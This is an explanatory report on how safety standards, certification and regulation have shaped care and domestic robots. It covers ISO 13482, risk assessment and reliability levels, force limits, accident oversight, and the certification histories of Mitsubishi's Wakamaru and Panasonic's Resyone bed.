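# How safety assurance shaped the use of eldercare and domestic robots

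## What are care robots, and who asks for proof that they are safe?

Care robots are machines that help old, ill or disabled people with daily life, or help the people who look after them. Domestic robots do household chores such as vacuuming and mowing. Both work close to people who have no training in handling machinery, some of whom cannot get out of the way. Companies have sold such machines since the early 2000s. Japan has pushed especially hard for them because its working-age population is shrinking while the need for care grows. Robots might ease the shortage of carers, but they might also drop someone, trap a hand or knock a frail person over, so governments, insurers and buyers have asked makers to prove that their robots are safe.

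Japanese officials use the word "robot" loosely. *ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業 製品化機器一覧*, a product list from a development programme of the economy ministry (METI) and the medical research agency (AMED), includes powered suits and lifting machines, but also a bedside flush toilet and several bed sensors. In June 2024 the government added three fields to its official priorities and renamed the whole group "care technology" (health ministry, MHLW, 2025), which is a more accurate name for the products on the list.

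### What the machines do to a person

For safety, the useful way to sort these machines is by what they do to the person next to them.

Some care robots lift or carry people. Panasonic's Resyone Plus is an electric care bed, part of which detaches and becomes a reclining wheelchair, so a carer can get someone out of bed without lifting them. Others support walking, such as the powered outdoor walking cart from the Japanese firm RT.Works on the METI and AMED list. Others only monitor people, such as Nemuri SCAN, a sensor sheet under the mattress that detects turning, breathing and heartbeat. It can alert staff when the person wakes, sits up or leaves the bed, according to Okayama City's *眠りＳＣＡＮ*, an information sheet for care homes that want to borrow the sensor. Companion robots such as Paro, a furry mechanical seal from a Japanese public research institute, respond to touch and voice. Some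 robots do housework, and the best known of these is iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner.

These machines fail in very different ways. Resyone Plus moves a person's whole weight, so a fault can injure them directly. With a sensor sheet, which doesn't lift anyone, the danger is that the alarm fails to sound. Crash tests and force limits don't address that risk.

The main international safety standard, ISO 13482:2014, has a narrower scope. It covers "personal care robots", meaning non-medical robots that improve a person's quality of life, and includes three types: the mobile servant, the physical assistant and the person carrier. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the UK's national standards body, BSI, gives the examples of opening curtains, picking things up from the floor, helping someone out of the bath, combing hair and carrying a passenger around a building. The standard excludes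 toys, medical robots and industrial robots. A motionless sensor sheet under a mattress does not seem to fit any of the three types either, although Japanese ministries have promoted such sensors alongside lifting robots for years.

### The vocabulary of proof, with one bed as the example

Assurance is evidence, given to someone who relies on it, that a product meets stated requirements. In 2009, Japan set out to build a system for producing such evidence when METI and its technology agency, NEDO, began a project on the safety of robots for daily living. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) led the work. JARI's news release *生活支援ロボットの国際安全規格 ISO13482 が発行されました* (2014) explains that these robots come into close contact with people, so before they could spread, the country needed safety techniques, rules, and a scheme for proving that a maker had taken proper precautions.

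A standard is a published, agreed set of requirements or test methods. The standard ISO 13482 came out on 1 February 2014, following Japanese proposals from that project. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets requirements, either by the maker's own declaration or through an outside body. Panasonic chose an outside body, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA).

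Certification is the written confirmation that such a body issues. The Panasonic engineer 河上 (2014) recorded in *離床アシストベッド「リショーネ」導入効果測定報告* that JQA certified the original Resyone on 17 February 2014, the first certificate anywhere under the new standard. A year earlier, JQA had certified a wearable robot, Cyberdyne's HAL, against a draft of the standard. According to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, the assessor tests the product and reviews the company's design management, risk assessment and factory quality control. It then decides whether to grant a licence, and continues to monitor the maker after granting one.

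Each certificate covers one model, so a new model needs its own. The changes in Resyone Plus were fairly modest: the wheelchair could now sit on either side of the bed, the armrests had covers, and the controller guided the carer through each step. Panasonic still had to apply to JQA again. According to Panasonic's *離床アシストロボット「リショーネPlus」がISO13482に基づく認証を取得* (2017), it received the certificate on 16 January 2017, four days before the bed went on sale.

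Other official-looking documents can easily be mistaken for certification. The health ministry (MHLW) publishes a catalogue of robots that care homes can borrow, *介護ロボットの試用貸出リスト* (2023). Its preface warns that the information comes mostly from the makers, and that the association behind the list does not guarantee that any of the robots are effective or safe.

The last term, intended use, matters most because it decides which rules apply. It means the purpose, users and setting that the maker declares. The official scope, reproduced in Genorma's *EN ISO 13482:2014* (2014), covers a robot both in its intended use and in conditions that the maker could reasonably foresee. So Panasonic cannot design only for the carer who follows the manual. But the maker has some choice in what to declare. An ordinary electric care bed for the home has a separate Japanese standard, JIS T 9254, and JQA is one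 of three bodies behind its certification guideline from JISCBA (2008), a council of Japanese certifiers. Different requirements can therefore apply to much the same furniture, depending on whether it is declared a bed or a robot.

A maker that claims its robot treats patients must follow medical-device law instead. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) found definitions and categories so unclear that devices shift between medical-device rules and non-medical norms such as the personal care standard. They think this hampers both compliance and safety, because makers can't tell which tests a robot has to pass without knowing its category.

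### Who can ask, and what they can withhold

Five kinds of organisation can ask a robot maker for proof. Each has something different to refuse.

- Product regulators control access to the market. They can stop sales of a dangerous machine and have it recalled from people's homes.
- Medical-device regulators control medical claims. A maker without their clearance may still be able to sell a robot as a care aid, but not as a treatment.
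- Care payers control money. Japan's long-term care insurance subsidises the rental of set types of equipment, and a rental firm's catalogue, Tokai's *特殊寝台ができること* (2026), shows them: care beds, wheelchairs, hoists, walkers, detectors for people who wander, and a few more. There is no heading for robots. When Panasonic began renting out Resyone Plus in 2017, it told families that insurance coverage varied from one municipality to the next.
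- Liability insurers control cover against claims for injury or damage. A business that cannot get cover may not dare to put a machine next to a frail person, whatever the law permits.
- Care homes control the purchase. Resyone Plus cost 900,000 yen before tax, delivery and assembly, and Panasonic presented the JQA certificate as the thing that would let care sites adopt it with peace of mind.

ISO 13482 is still not compulsory. The Bristol roboticists Winfield and Studley (2023) stress in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that standards are voluntary until a regulation demands one or a third party makes it a commercial necessity, for instance by writing it into a contract. If a care home buys only certified machines, a maker must get its robots certified to sell to that home, just as it would if a rule required it.

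The law can also give a standard weight without requiring its use. According to its foreword, BSI's *BS EN ISO 13482:2014* (2014), the British edition of the European version, offers "one means" of meeting the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. A standard gains legal weight later, when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) restates the rule that, from that date, authorities must presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers can still prove safety another way, but this is usually harder because they must argue each point from scratch.

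Firms may also have to defend their robots' safety in court. A British firm doesn't break the law by not mentioning ISO 13482, but BSI warns that a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident. This gives insurers a reason to consider the standard when they price the risk of a lawsuit. A firm that falsely claims to comply risks being reported to Trading Standards, the local consumer-protection service.

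### Do robots in private homes escape oversight?

In Britain, robots in hospitals and care homes arguably fall under the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety and investigates industrial accidents, because those places are workplaces. Winfield and Studley argue that the same robot in a private home is "not subject to any regulatory oversight". They conclude that when a robot injures someone at home, no agency is responsible for finding out what happened, how the machine failed and how to prevent a repeat. They contrast this with self-driving cars in the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious crashes.

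General product-safety law applies to products wherever they are used, including at home. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, allows businesses to sell consumers only safe products. It covers anything consumers are likely to use, even if the maker intended it for professionals, so it would cover a care-home robot that ends up in a private home. Makers must analyse the risks before sale and keep the technical file for ten years. Assessors must weigh the risks to users, including older people and people with disabilities, and consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant.

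Many robots count as machinery. Machinery law sets the safety requirements for the risks it covers, and the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) covers the rest. The European Commission's slides *What is new in the GPSR for harmonised products?* explain that the regulation's duty to report accidents also applies to machinery, unless machinery law already has an equivalent.

Winfield and Studley were writing in 2023, before the regulation began to apply on 13 December 2024, according to European Union guidelines. They were also writing mainly about Britain, where it applies only in Northern Ireland. But the regulation replaced a European directive from 2001, and Britain has had its own General Product Safety Regulations since 2005, so there was already oversight of the product. A private home lacks oversight of how the robot is used, with no employer legally required to keep it in good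 order and no safety inspector who might visit.

Their point about accidents is much better supported. Under Article 20 of the European Union regulation, a maker must notify the authorities when its product is involved in a death or serious harm to health. This duty begins when the maker learns of the accident, so it depends on somebody telling the maker. The notice has to give the circumstances only "if known". Under separate European Union guidelines, only the businesses concerned can use the online gateway for these notices. These rules get a report to the authorities, but they don't require anyone to go to the house and examine the robot.

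Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a public body, analyses product accidents as well as collecting reports of them. Its *介護ベッドの事故防止対策報告書* (2022) covers ways to prevent accidents with care beds. An annex describes individual cases. In one, an older person slid off the edge of the bed and trapped an arm between a side rail and a grab bar. In another, a person suffocated with their neck caught in a similar gap, which was too wide because somebody had fitted the rail the wrong way round. The annex sorts cases by severity and frequency and proposes remedies, such as replacing rental beds with ones that meet the newer Japanese standard. It lists the bed in the trapped-arm case as meeting the 2009 edition of JIS T 9254. That bed still carried a serious residual risk, the engineering term for risk that remains after all protective measures.

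NITE's study covered beds, not robots, and reviewing past cases is very different from investigating an accident at the scene. But Resyone Plus is a bed for most of the day, and NITE's work is strong evidence that someone does look into accidents with home care equipment. It is much less clear how well this approach would work for accidents caused by a software error.

### Slowed, redirected or largely unaffected?

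In Panasonic's *Interview with the developer of Resyone* (2019), Yohei Kume, who had worked on nursing robots at the company since 2006, describes an earlier machine that picked a person up in its arms, the way a groom carries a bride. The team gave up on it because the person might fall, there was little room for another large device beside the bed and the wheelchair, and both carers and residents might feel uneasy about an unfamiliar robot. Resyone dealt with all three problems by combining the bed with the wheelchair.

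The evidence that safety demands led Panasonic to a different machine is weak. The new design does remove a hazard through its shape, without needing sensors to catch a falling person, which engineers call inherently safe design. But two of Kume's three reasons have little to do with proof of safety, and no regulator, standard or insurer comes up in the interview. 河上 also lists demonstrations at trade fairs in 2011, three years before ISO 13482 existed. Japan's robot-safety project had been running since 2009, so Panasonic's engineers may well have known that they would have to prove the machine's safety to someone. The simpler explanation is that they worried about dropping people, and would have done so without any standard.

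Demands for proof of safety may have slowed the spread of care and home robots. If so, there should be finished machines waiting on tests, or makers who quit over the cost of testing. The demands may instead have led makers to build robots that touch people less or push less hard, or to claim less for their robots. Or they may have mattered little compared with price and usefulness, in which case certified robots should have struggled to sell about as often as uncertified ones.

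## What does the safety standard for personal care robots require?

ISO 13482:2014 mostly sets out a procedure. The maker looks for everything about its robot that could hurt someone, deals with each danger in a set order, and keeps evidence that the measures work. For example, a motorised aid that lifts a person from a bed to a chair may have a hinged arm that could close on somebody's hand. The maker would have to consider that danger at every stage, but the standard gives very little guidance on how hard the arm may press.

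### Which machines the standard covers

The standard, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), excludes toys, medical robots and industrial robots, as well as robots that fly, travel on water, move faster than 20 km/h or serve armed forces. ISO defines a robot as a powered mechanism with at least two programmable axes and some autonomy, so a lifting aid with a single motor might not qualify. But a fairly simple machine can still come under the standard, because ISO also covers "robotic devices", which have too few axes or too little autonomy to be robots, and treats them as personal care robots when they are used for personal care.

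The three robot types are broader than their names suggest. A mobile servant travels to handle objects or exchange information, so a wheeled robot that only talks could be one. A person carrier takes people to a destination. A physical assistant adds to what someone's body can do. Some strap onto the person, like a powered suit, and others stay separate, like a powered walking aid. The lifting aid fits best among the separate ones, though it resembles a person carrier when it moves someone across a room.

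### Finding the danger and judging its size

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The standard's clauses cover hazards such as battery charging, sharp edges, wrong autonomous decisions, and people failing to notice the robot. An annex lists typical hazards, but ISO warns makers not to treat the list as complete, and they must identify the hazards of each design themselves.

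Some of the points that ISO singles out for this search apply directly to the trapped hand. Users differ in knowledge, physical condition and body shape, and a robot can move normally when nobody expects it to. A resident with dementia, for example, might grab the lifting arm just as the carer presses the button.

The maker then has to estimate the risk and must choose how to measure it. Massardi, Pinto-Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, point out that standards don't specify how to measure probability or severity. For their survey of people who work with exoskeletons, they scored each kind of event from 1 to 3 for both frequency and severity, then multiplied the two. They warn that they set the bands by their own judgment and that the scores are not real risk levels.

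Scores on this scale still depend heavily on the assessor. An arm that breaks a finger (severity 3) a few times a year (frequency 2) scores 6, which falls in the top band. If the team thinks it will happen less often (frequency 1), the score is 3, in the middle band. Before anyone has used the machine, both estimates may be reasonable.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the application and the intended use. The maker has to show that the residual risk is acceptable and convince any outside assessor.

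### Protecting the hand

The order of protective measures comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. *生活支援ロボットの安全性評価に関する検討* (井上, 2019), a paper from a public testing institute in Kanagawa, describes the three steps as Japanese engineers apply them to care robots: they change the design, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the user.

The maker of the lifting aid could design out the danger by moving the hinge out of reach, leaving a gap too wide to crush a hand, or fitting a motor too weak to injure one. Inherently safe design like this doesn't rely on detecting the hand. But the motor must still be strong enough to lift an adult, which limits how much the maker can weaken it.

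The next step is to add guards and protective devices. A cover could close off the hinge, or a pressure-sensitive strip along the arm could trigger a protective stop, which ISO defines as an interruption that lets motion cease in an orderly way. For robots that move around, ISO describes zones in which the robot must slow down or stop when it detects a person. Zones are much less useful for a lifting aid, which has to hold the person. Its maker must instead decide which contact to permit, classing contact with the sling as "allowed contact" but excluding contact inside the hinge.

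Manufacturers warn users about any remaining risk through markings on the machine, a user manual and a service manual. The lifting aid might carry a picture of a hand caught in a hinge, with an instruction to keep the resident's arms folded. This is the weakest protection because it depends on carers remembering the instruction, even when they are tired at night.

### How reliable must a protective stop be?

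The pressure-sensitive strip protects a hand only if the strip, the electronics that read it and the switch that cuts the motor all work. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. ISO 13482 takes its approach partly from ISO 13849, a machinery standard that grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the least reliable) to e (the most reliable).

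Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it can leave the machine unable to protect someone when necessary. A fault that makes the lifting aid stop unnecessarily doesn't count.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that these grades depend on at least the severity of the injury, the person's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding harm. On the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a serious injury with rare exposure calls for level c if the person can get out of the way and level d if they can't. A factory worker can often pull a hand away from a hinge in time, but a resident who has had a stroke may not be able to, so the same hinge can need a more reliable stop in a care home.

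The rates look tiny until one multiplies them by a large number of robots. Suppose that 10,000 lifting aids run for 8 hours a day, every day of the year, and that each has a protective stop with a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range for level d. Then:

- Hours of operation per year: 10,000 × 8 × 365 = 29.2 million
- Dangerous failures per year: 29,200,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 14.6

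So there would be about 15 such failures a year across the fleet. A single robot would have one every 685 years on average. The same fleet gives these totals at each level:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 292 to 2,920 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 88 to 292 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 to 88 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 to 29 |
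| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 to 3 |

### Why a failure is not yet an injury

A broken stop on a robot injures someone only if a hand gets into the hinge before the fault is found. How often that happens depends on both how often the stop fails and how long the fault stays hidden.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hand gets into the hinge once in every 100 hours of operation, and that a carer tests the stop every morning. A stop that fails at a random time would stay broken for about four operating hours on average before the carer finds out. The chance that a hand gets into the hinge in that time is about 4%. Across the fleet, 14.6 failures a year would lead to about 0.6 trappings a year without a working stop, or roughly one every 20 months.

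If nobody ever tests the stop, it stays broken until someone next gets a hand in the hinge, which would take less than two weeks on average. Nearly all of the 15 failures would then end with an unprotected hand in a closing hinge. The morning test reduces that number about 25-fold with no change to the machine. A care home manager can assign the test to a member of staff, but in a private home nobody may be responsible for it.

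Getting trapped without protection doesn't always cause an injury, if the motor is weak or the edges are soft. People can also get hurt when every component works. If the maker sets the strip to trigger at too high a force, the machine can break a frail finger even if the stop works every time. Performance levels measure how dependably the control system does what its designers specified, but the specification itself may be wrong.

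Stopping a robot is not always safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) discusses the assumption in industrial robot standards that a machine is safe once it has stopped, which fails for a robot that has to balance. A lifting aid has a milder version of this problem. If it stops halfway, the resident is left hanging, and a hand caught in the hinge stays trapped. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* similarly warns that, although standards often recommend emergency stops, a sudden stop could harm someone whom a robot is dressing or helping to balance.

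This criticism applies to designers who default to a stop button, but less to ISO 13482 itself, which defines a "safe state" as any condition where the robot poses no impending hazard. The lifting aid could reach such a state by opening the hinge slightly and then lowering the person slowly. But this routine needs power, sensors and software to keep working during an emergency, so it is harder to prove reliable than a switch that cuts the current.

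### Checking the evidence

In ISO's terms, verification confirms that the robot meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of its particular intended use. To verify the lifting aid, a tester could press an artificial hand into the hinge and measure the force at which the arm stops. To validate it, the tester would check whether the strip still works with a blanket over it and whether its setting suits a swollen, arthritic hand.

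Outside assessors may review a robot's source code as well as test the machine, according to Memmesheimer and colleagues, whose team included staff from the German accident insurers' research institute and the certifier TÜV SÜD. For certain laser scanners, a standard calls for testing with cylinders or cones that represent a body or a limb. One of the coverings used on them is a black material that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers.

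Factory tests cannot cover what happens after delivery. *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots* (Nakabo, 2019) argues that safety depends on how users operate and manage a robot as well as on the machine itself. Japan therefore developed a separate standard, JIS Y 1001, for organisations that provide services with robots. For example, the maker of the lifting aid can write the morning test into the manual, but only the care home can make sure that someone does it.

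### How hard may a robot press?

The standard's largest gap concerns force. Its scope includes a warning that, for impacts such as collisions, "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on pain or injury limits existed at the time. The research it mentions concerned adults' pain tolerance. ISO added that future editions might include fuller figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. A maker could use limits from other sources but would have to show that they were appropriate for its robot.

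Two years later, ISO/TS 15066:2016, a specification for industrial robots that work alongside factory staff, gave numerical limits on contact force and pressure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, explains that an annex links these limits to the robot's speed in a brief impact, using effective mass, contact area and the stiffness of the body part.

A robot arm hitting a person behaves roughly like a weight hitting a spring. If the arm has effective mass m and speed v, and the body part has stiffness k, the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², is stored in the compressed body part as F²/2k, where F is the peak force. Setting the two equal gives F = v√(mk). Doubling the speed doubles the force, so a limit on force is also a limit on speed. The average pressure is the force divided by the contact area, which is why a sharp edge hurts more than a padded one.

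A trapped hand is different because it can't bounce away. The specification treats this as "quasi-static" contact, in which the force depends mainly on how hard the motor keeps pushing. Slowing the lifting aid would give the person more time to react, but it wouldn't make the final squeeze gentler.

### The case for leaving the numbers out

There were good reasons not to set limits in 2014. Limits based on healthy adults could have made a robot seem safe for a 90-year-old with brittle bones and thin skin when it wasn't. A single force limit high enough for a robot that must press on a person's body to lift them would also have let a robot that fetches cups hit people harder than it needed to, while a lower limit would have ruled out the lifting robot. Because the standard leaves the limits open, each maker has to justify its choice for the people who will use the machine, and can use better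 data as soon as it appears.

The industrial standards suggest that makers need both numerical limits and their own judgment. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, cut its chapter on risk assessment to a single requirement to follow ISO 12100. So even makers of factory robots, who had published contact limits to work with, still have to assess their own machines.

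However, an open requirement is hard on newcomers. ISO tried to help with two technical reports that give guidance without adding requirements. The application guide, ISO/TR 23482-2 (ISO's *Robotics*, 2019), includes extra help for readers with little experience of risk assessment. The other report, ISO/TR 23482-1, followed in 2020. According to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, it covers test methods for physical hazards, endurance, static stability and the reliability of autonomous decisions, with advice on test conditions, choosing samples and reporting results.

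The guidance also contains worked risk assessments. Massardi and colleagues describe a partial one for a wearable robot, with ten hazards: five mechanical, two electrical, and one each for heat, discomfort and dust. This is a useful model, but the maker of a lifting aid still has to identify the hazards of its own device and justify the limits it sets.

In October 2021, Japan began a project to write additional safety guidelines for makers of care robots, led by Isamu Kajitani of the national research institute AIST. The project's final report, AMED's *Development of Safety Guideline of Robotic devices for Nursing care*, states that inexperienced developers find it difficult to decide on safety measures through a separate risk assessment for each product. The team therefore defined measurable safety performance and test methods for functions that similar products share. It covered wearable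 transfer aids, non-wearable transfer aids, and outdoor mobility aids. AMED's November 2024 summary scheduled the guidelines for March 2025, with drafts for national standards to follow.

Numbers were easier to set by then because the team could study products already on the market. Leaving them out of the standard was sensible in 2014, when hardly anyone knew what a typical care robot would look like. By the 2020s, the omission was harder to defend for familiar products such as transfer aids. The project is also decent evidence that the standard burdened newcomers, since a government agency paid for more than three years of work to reduce that burden. It doesn't show how many makers gave up or were late to market.

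### What critics say is missing

Several criticisms concern people and places that the standard handles badly. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, identified gaps in its treatment of such robots and called for a new standard. When Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated two cleaning robots and a library robot between 2023 and 2025, the available test methods came mostly from industry and assumed healthy, working-age adults who had learned about the risks of their workplace. Children and older people in a park don't fit that description, and neither do most care home residents. The team's safety experts had to adapt the industrial tests.

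ISO was aware of this weakness. In a footnote to the 2014 edition, it supplies no better data but tells makers to consider whether the data in two of the standards that edition relies on, including one on how fast people's limbs approach a machine, apply to elderly people and children.

*Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* makes another complaint, that robot standards seldom consider the dangers a building poses to a robot's operation. This seems overstated for ISO 13482, which includes a clause on hazardous environmental conditions and an instruction for makers of mobile robots to consider unexpected floor surfaces. Still, a robot maker can do little about a steep ramp or a loose rug in someone else's house.

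The more serious criticism is about psychological harm. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users on their wellbeing. The participants worried mainly about emotional safety, for example that someone might become attached to a robot that can't return the affection, or might tell it too much. The researchers concluded that ISO 13482 "does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety". Shukla, Oliver and Puig (2018), in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, had similarly argued that robots that stimulate people mentally needed their own guidelines for cognitive interaction, because the existing requirements dealt with physical interaction.

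The standard has a clause on hazards from stress, posture and usage, and the 2024 draft of the next edition has a separate heading for mental stress. But stress from working with an awkward or frightening machine is quite different from loneliness, deception or dependence, which none of the main headings in either edition mentions. For such "ethical" hazards, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points to BS 8611, a British guide from 2016 that helps designers assess ethical risks alongside physical ones.

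This gap makes the standard a poor test of companion robots. A soft, light, slow furry robot would have few physical hazards to assess compared with a lifting aid, regardless of its effect on its owner's state of mind. If the standard influenced which robots companies built, it would have favoured machines that avoid physical contact, even where they carried emotional risks that nobody had to measure.

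### The second edition

Makers have worked with the 2014 edition for more than twelve years. ISO confirmed it in 2020, and Serbia's standards body lists it as due for revision since July 2021. National bodies voted on a draft of the second edition between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026, and there was no sign of publication by early December 2026.

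ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that went to the vote, widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. It covers stationary, mobile and wearable machines for personal and professional use. It applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of those uses is within scope, which makes it harder to avoid the standard by adding an unrelated function. The draft excludes robot vacuums and lawnmowers where other standards already cover them.

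The draft also adds clauses on cyber security, data privacy and robots that use lifts, and gives wearable robots their own chapter. For most hazards, it now follows the same sequence of design, safeguarding, information for use, and testing. A binding annex of about 17 pages sets performance requirements for safety functions, so makers would have less freedom to decide how reliable a robot's protective stop should be.

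The draft may no longer cover some machines, because it drops the clauses on person carriers and explicitly excludes requirements for transporting people. It's unclear whether moving someone from a bed to a chair counts as transport. The new edition would easily cover the lifting aid's hinge, motor and protective stop, but the maker might need another standard for the few metres the aid travels with a person on board.

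## How were the first care robots certified, and what did certification change?

In 2005, nine years before ISO 13482 came out, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was about to sell a home robot called Wakamaru. It was meant to live with a family. It moved around the house, started conversations, kept track of people's schedules, and emailed the owner if something seemed wrong while they were out. No Japanese law required anyone to check that it was safe. Some service robots had already appeared at the 2005 world exposition in Aichi, but only with insurance in place and staff watching them, and a family would have no such staff at home.

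### Wakamaru, certified without a standard

Mitsubishi turned to a small non-profit body, the Safety Engineering Laboratory. Kabe, Hiura and colleagues describe what followed in *サービスロボットの安全認証*. Kabe worked for the laboratory and Hiura for Mitsubishi, so people from both the certifier and the maker wrote this account together.

The laboratory reviewed Mitsubishi's risk assessment, test results, manual and quality control, but ran no tests of its own. It used general safety standards, such as ISO 12100, to judge whether the company had done as well as the technology of the day allowed.

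Mitsubishi's case rested on inherently safe design. The robot ran on 30 volts or less, and no motor exceeded 70 watts. An eye doctor advised on the hands, which might poke a child in the eye, and Mitsubishi made them soft, with large smooth curves. The company also checked that the robot's radio emissions didn't disturb pacemakers.

Mitsubishi took its collision limits from car crash tests. JARI, the car research institute, ran impact tests, and in normal use the robot stayed below 45 g of chest acceleration and 500 on the Head Injury Criterion, in line with the best car safety ratings. To calculate that criterion, engineers take the head's average acceleration in g over a short interval, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the interval in seconds. The score is the highest value for any interval. A steady 64 g for 15 milliseconds gives 64^2.5 × 0.015, or about 490. Padding that halves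 the acceleration and doubles the duration cuts the score by about 65%.

Mitsubishi argued that Wakamaru's motors were too weak to cause serious harm, even if radio interference sent the robot out of control and it ran into somebody. Safety therefore didn't depend on the sensors, and nobody had to prove that they would prevent such a collision. The robot needed no duplicate circuits or elaborate self-checks, and it had no emergency stop.

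This argument works well for collisions, but it has gaps. Power is force times speed, so a 70-watt motor could push with 140 newtons at half a metre per second, but in principle with 1,400 newtons at a tenth of that speed. A low power rating alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gentle squeeze. Industrial robot makers once used 150 newtons alongside 80 watts as a guide for machines working near people, according to the slides *サービス･介護分野で人と協働するロボットの安全評価* by Ikeda, a government safety researcher who also co-wrote the Wakamaru paper.

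A weak motor also does not protect people if the robot falls on them. Mitsubishi foresaw that a child might hug Wakamaru and topple over with it, or that the robot might fall down the stairs. The company judged these risks small and addressed them with warnings in the manual.

The laboratory accepted all this and issued its certificate. Its staff and their co-authors cautioned that the result wouldn't apply to other robots, especially powerful ones or ones that learn.

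The robot sold badly anyway. According to Engadget's *Mitsubishi's Wakamaru bot isn't ready to integrate into society*, Mitsubishi hoped to sell 100 at more than $14,000 each. It received a few dozen orders and shipped fewer, partly because some customers had no internet access or had homes with several floors. The robot's conversation was limited, and buyers had expected it to sweep and cook. Mitsubishi switched to renting Wakamaru to companies, and worked on arms that could carry drinks and open doors. Stronger arms would also have weakened the safety case, but the main obstacle to a robot that could cook dinner in 2005 was that nobody knew how to build one.

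### Building a national system

By 2009 Japan's economy ministry, METI, believed that a lack of safety tests and rules was holding back the whole industry. NEDO's project record *事業原簿* (2014) argues for public money on the grounds that a company gained nothing commercially by declaring its own robot safe, and no single firm could build a testing system. Excessive safety rules would also do harm by making robots useless or too expensive. Officials had a commercial motive as well, because they feared that Japanese makers would have to hand their designs to European certifiers, who had a record of shaping rules to suit their home industries.

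The technology agency NEDO ran the project from July 2009 to February 2014 and spent 7.4 billion yen. JARI, the research institute AIST, the certifier JQA and others developed the tests and the certification scheme. Robot makers, including Panasonic, Cyberdyne, Honda and Toyota, supplied machines to try them on. The companies paid to develop their robots, and the project paid only for making them safe. Fuji Heavy Industries, which had brought a cleaning robot to the project, turned out to have misused public funds, and NEDO recovered the money.

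The project's test centre in Tsukuba, the Robot Safety Center, had rigs to test for collisions, trapped limbs, skin damage from worn devices, tipping over, vibration and electrical interference. Engineers could also inject faults into a robot's electronics to see whether its protective functions responded. AIST's *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards of lifestyle support* describes it as the first such centre in the world. After the project, the centre opened to paying customers.

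Meanwhile, project members submitted draft text to the ISO committee and led much of the discussion that produced ISO 13482. They also designed the certification scheme, which has two phases:

1. The assessor examines how the maker manages design work, then the concept, then the detailed design.
2. The assessor tests the product and inspects quality control at the factory.

An assessor can therefore object to the concept before the maker pays for production. This process was far more demanding than the Wakamaru review, in which the certifier read the maker's results once and did no testing.

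The system still had no agreed limit on how much harm was acceptable. At the project's evaluation in September 2014, a panel member asked what would happen when a robot made of metal or hard plastic hit someone. Fujikawa of JARI replied that there was no answer yet, according to NEDO's minutes of the meeting, *議事録* (2014). Participants from carmakers asked first whether anyone would die, while some from other industries thought it unacceptable for a customer's hand to bleed. Fujikawa expected the limits to be stricter for robots than for cars, and to differ by type of robot.

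The project's selectors also turned down several proposals for robots with arms that could fetch things or help people. Hirohisa Hirukawa of AIST, the project leader, told the panel that these proposals had seemed too dangerous. His team had wanted an arm to study. Safety concerns therefore steered public money away from the most versatile robots, but through a funding decision made before any certifier had seen them. The rejected robots might not have worked even if they had been funded.

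### How Panasonic got its bed through

Panasonic joined at the start with Roboticbed, the forerunner of Resyone, the bed that splits into a wheelchair. NEDO required a finished risk assessment and a full list of safety tests by March 2012. By the end of the project, each maker had to set pass marks, complete the tests and try the robot with likely users. NEDO's examples of useful safety technology for machines of this type included a safe stop when the battery suddenly fails and an easy way to free someone trapped by a broken robot.

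The hardest part was functional safety. Shimoda, Kume and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Functional Safety for Transfer Assist Robot "Roboticbed"*, called it the most important point in meeting the standard. Software makes it especially laborious. An engineer can use data on similar relays to estimate how often a relay will fail, but a programming mistake is present from the start and has no comparable failure rate. The maker must instead show, through a lot of paperwork, that it specified, wrote and checked the program with great care.

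*ロボティックベッドのソフトウェアレス機能安全設計・評価* (2014) describes a prototype safety control system for Panasonic's robotic bed that uses no software, and explains that software was left out because it takes many hours of work. This is some of the clearest evidence that the standard changed a care robot's design, although it changed the circuits that protect the user and not the bed's purpose.

Panasonic's Resyone bed was certified in February 2014, 16 days after ISO published the final standard. This was possible only because the standard, the certification scheme and the bed had been developed at the same time. Panasonic began selling the bed to care homes that June. The company may have delayed sales until it had the certificate, but it could equally have needed the time to prepare production.

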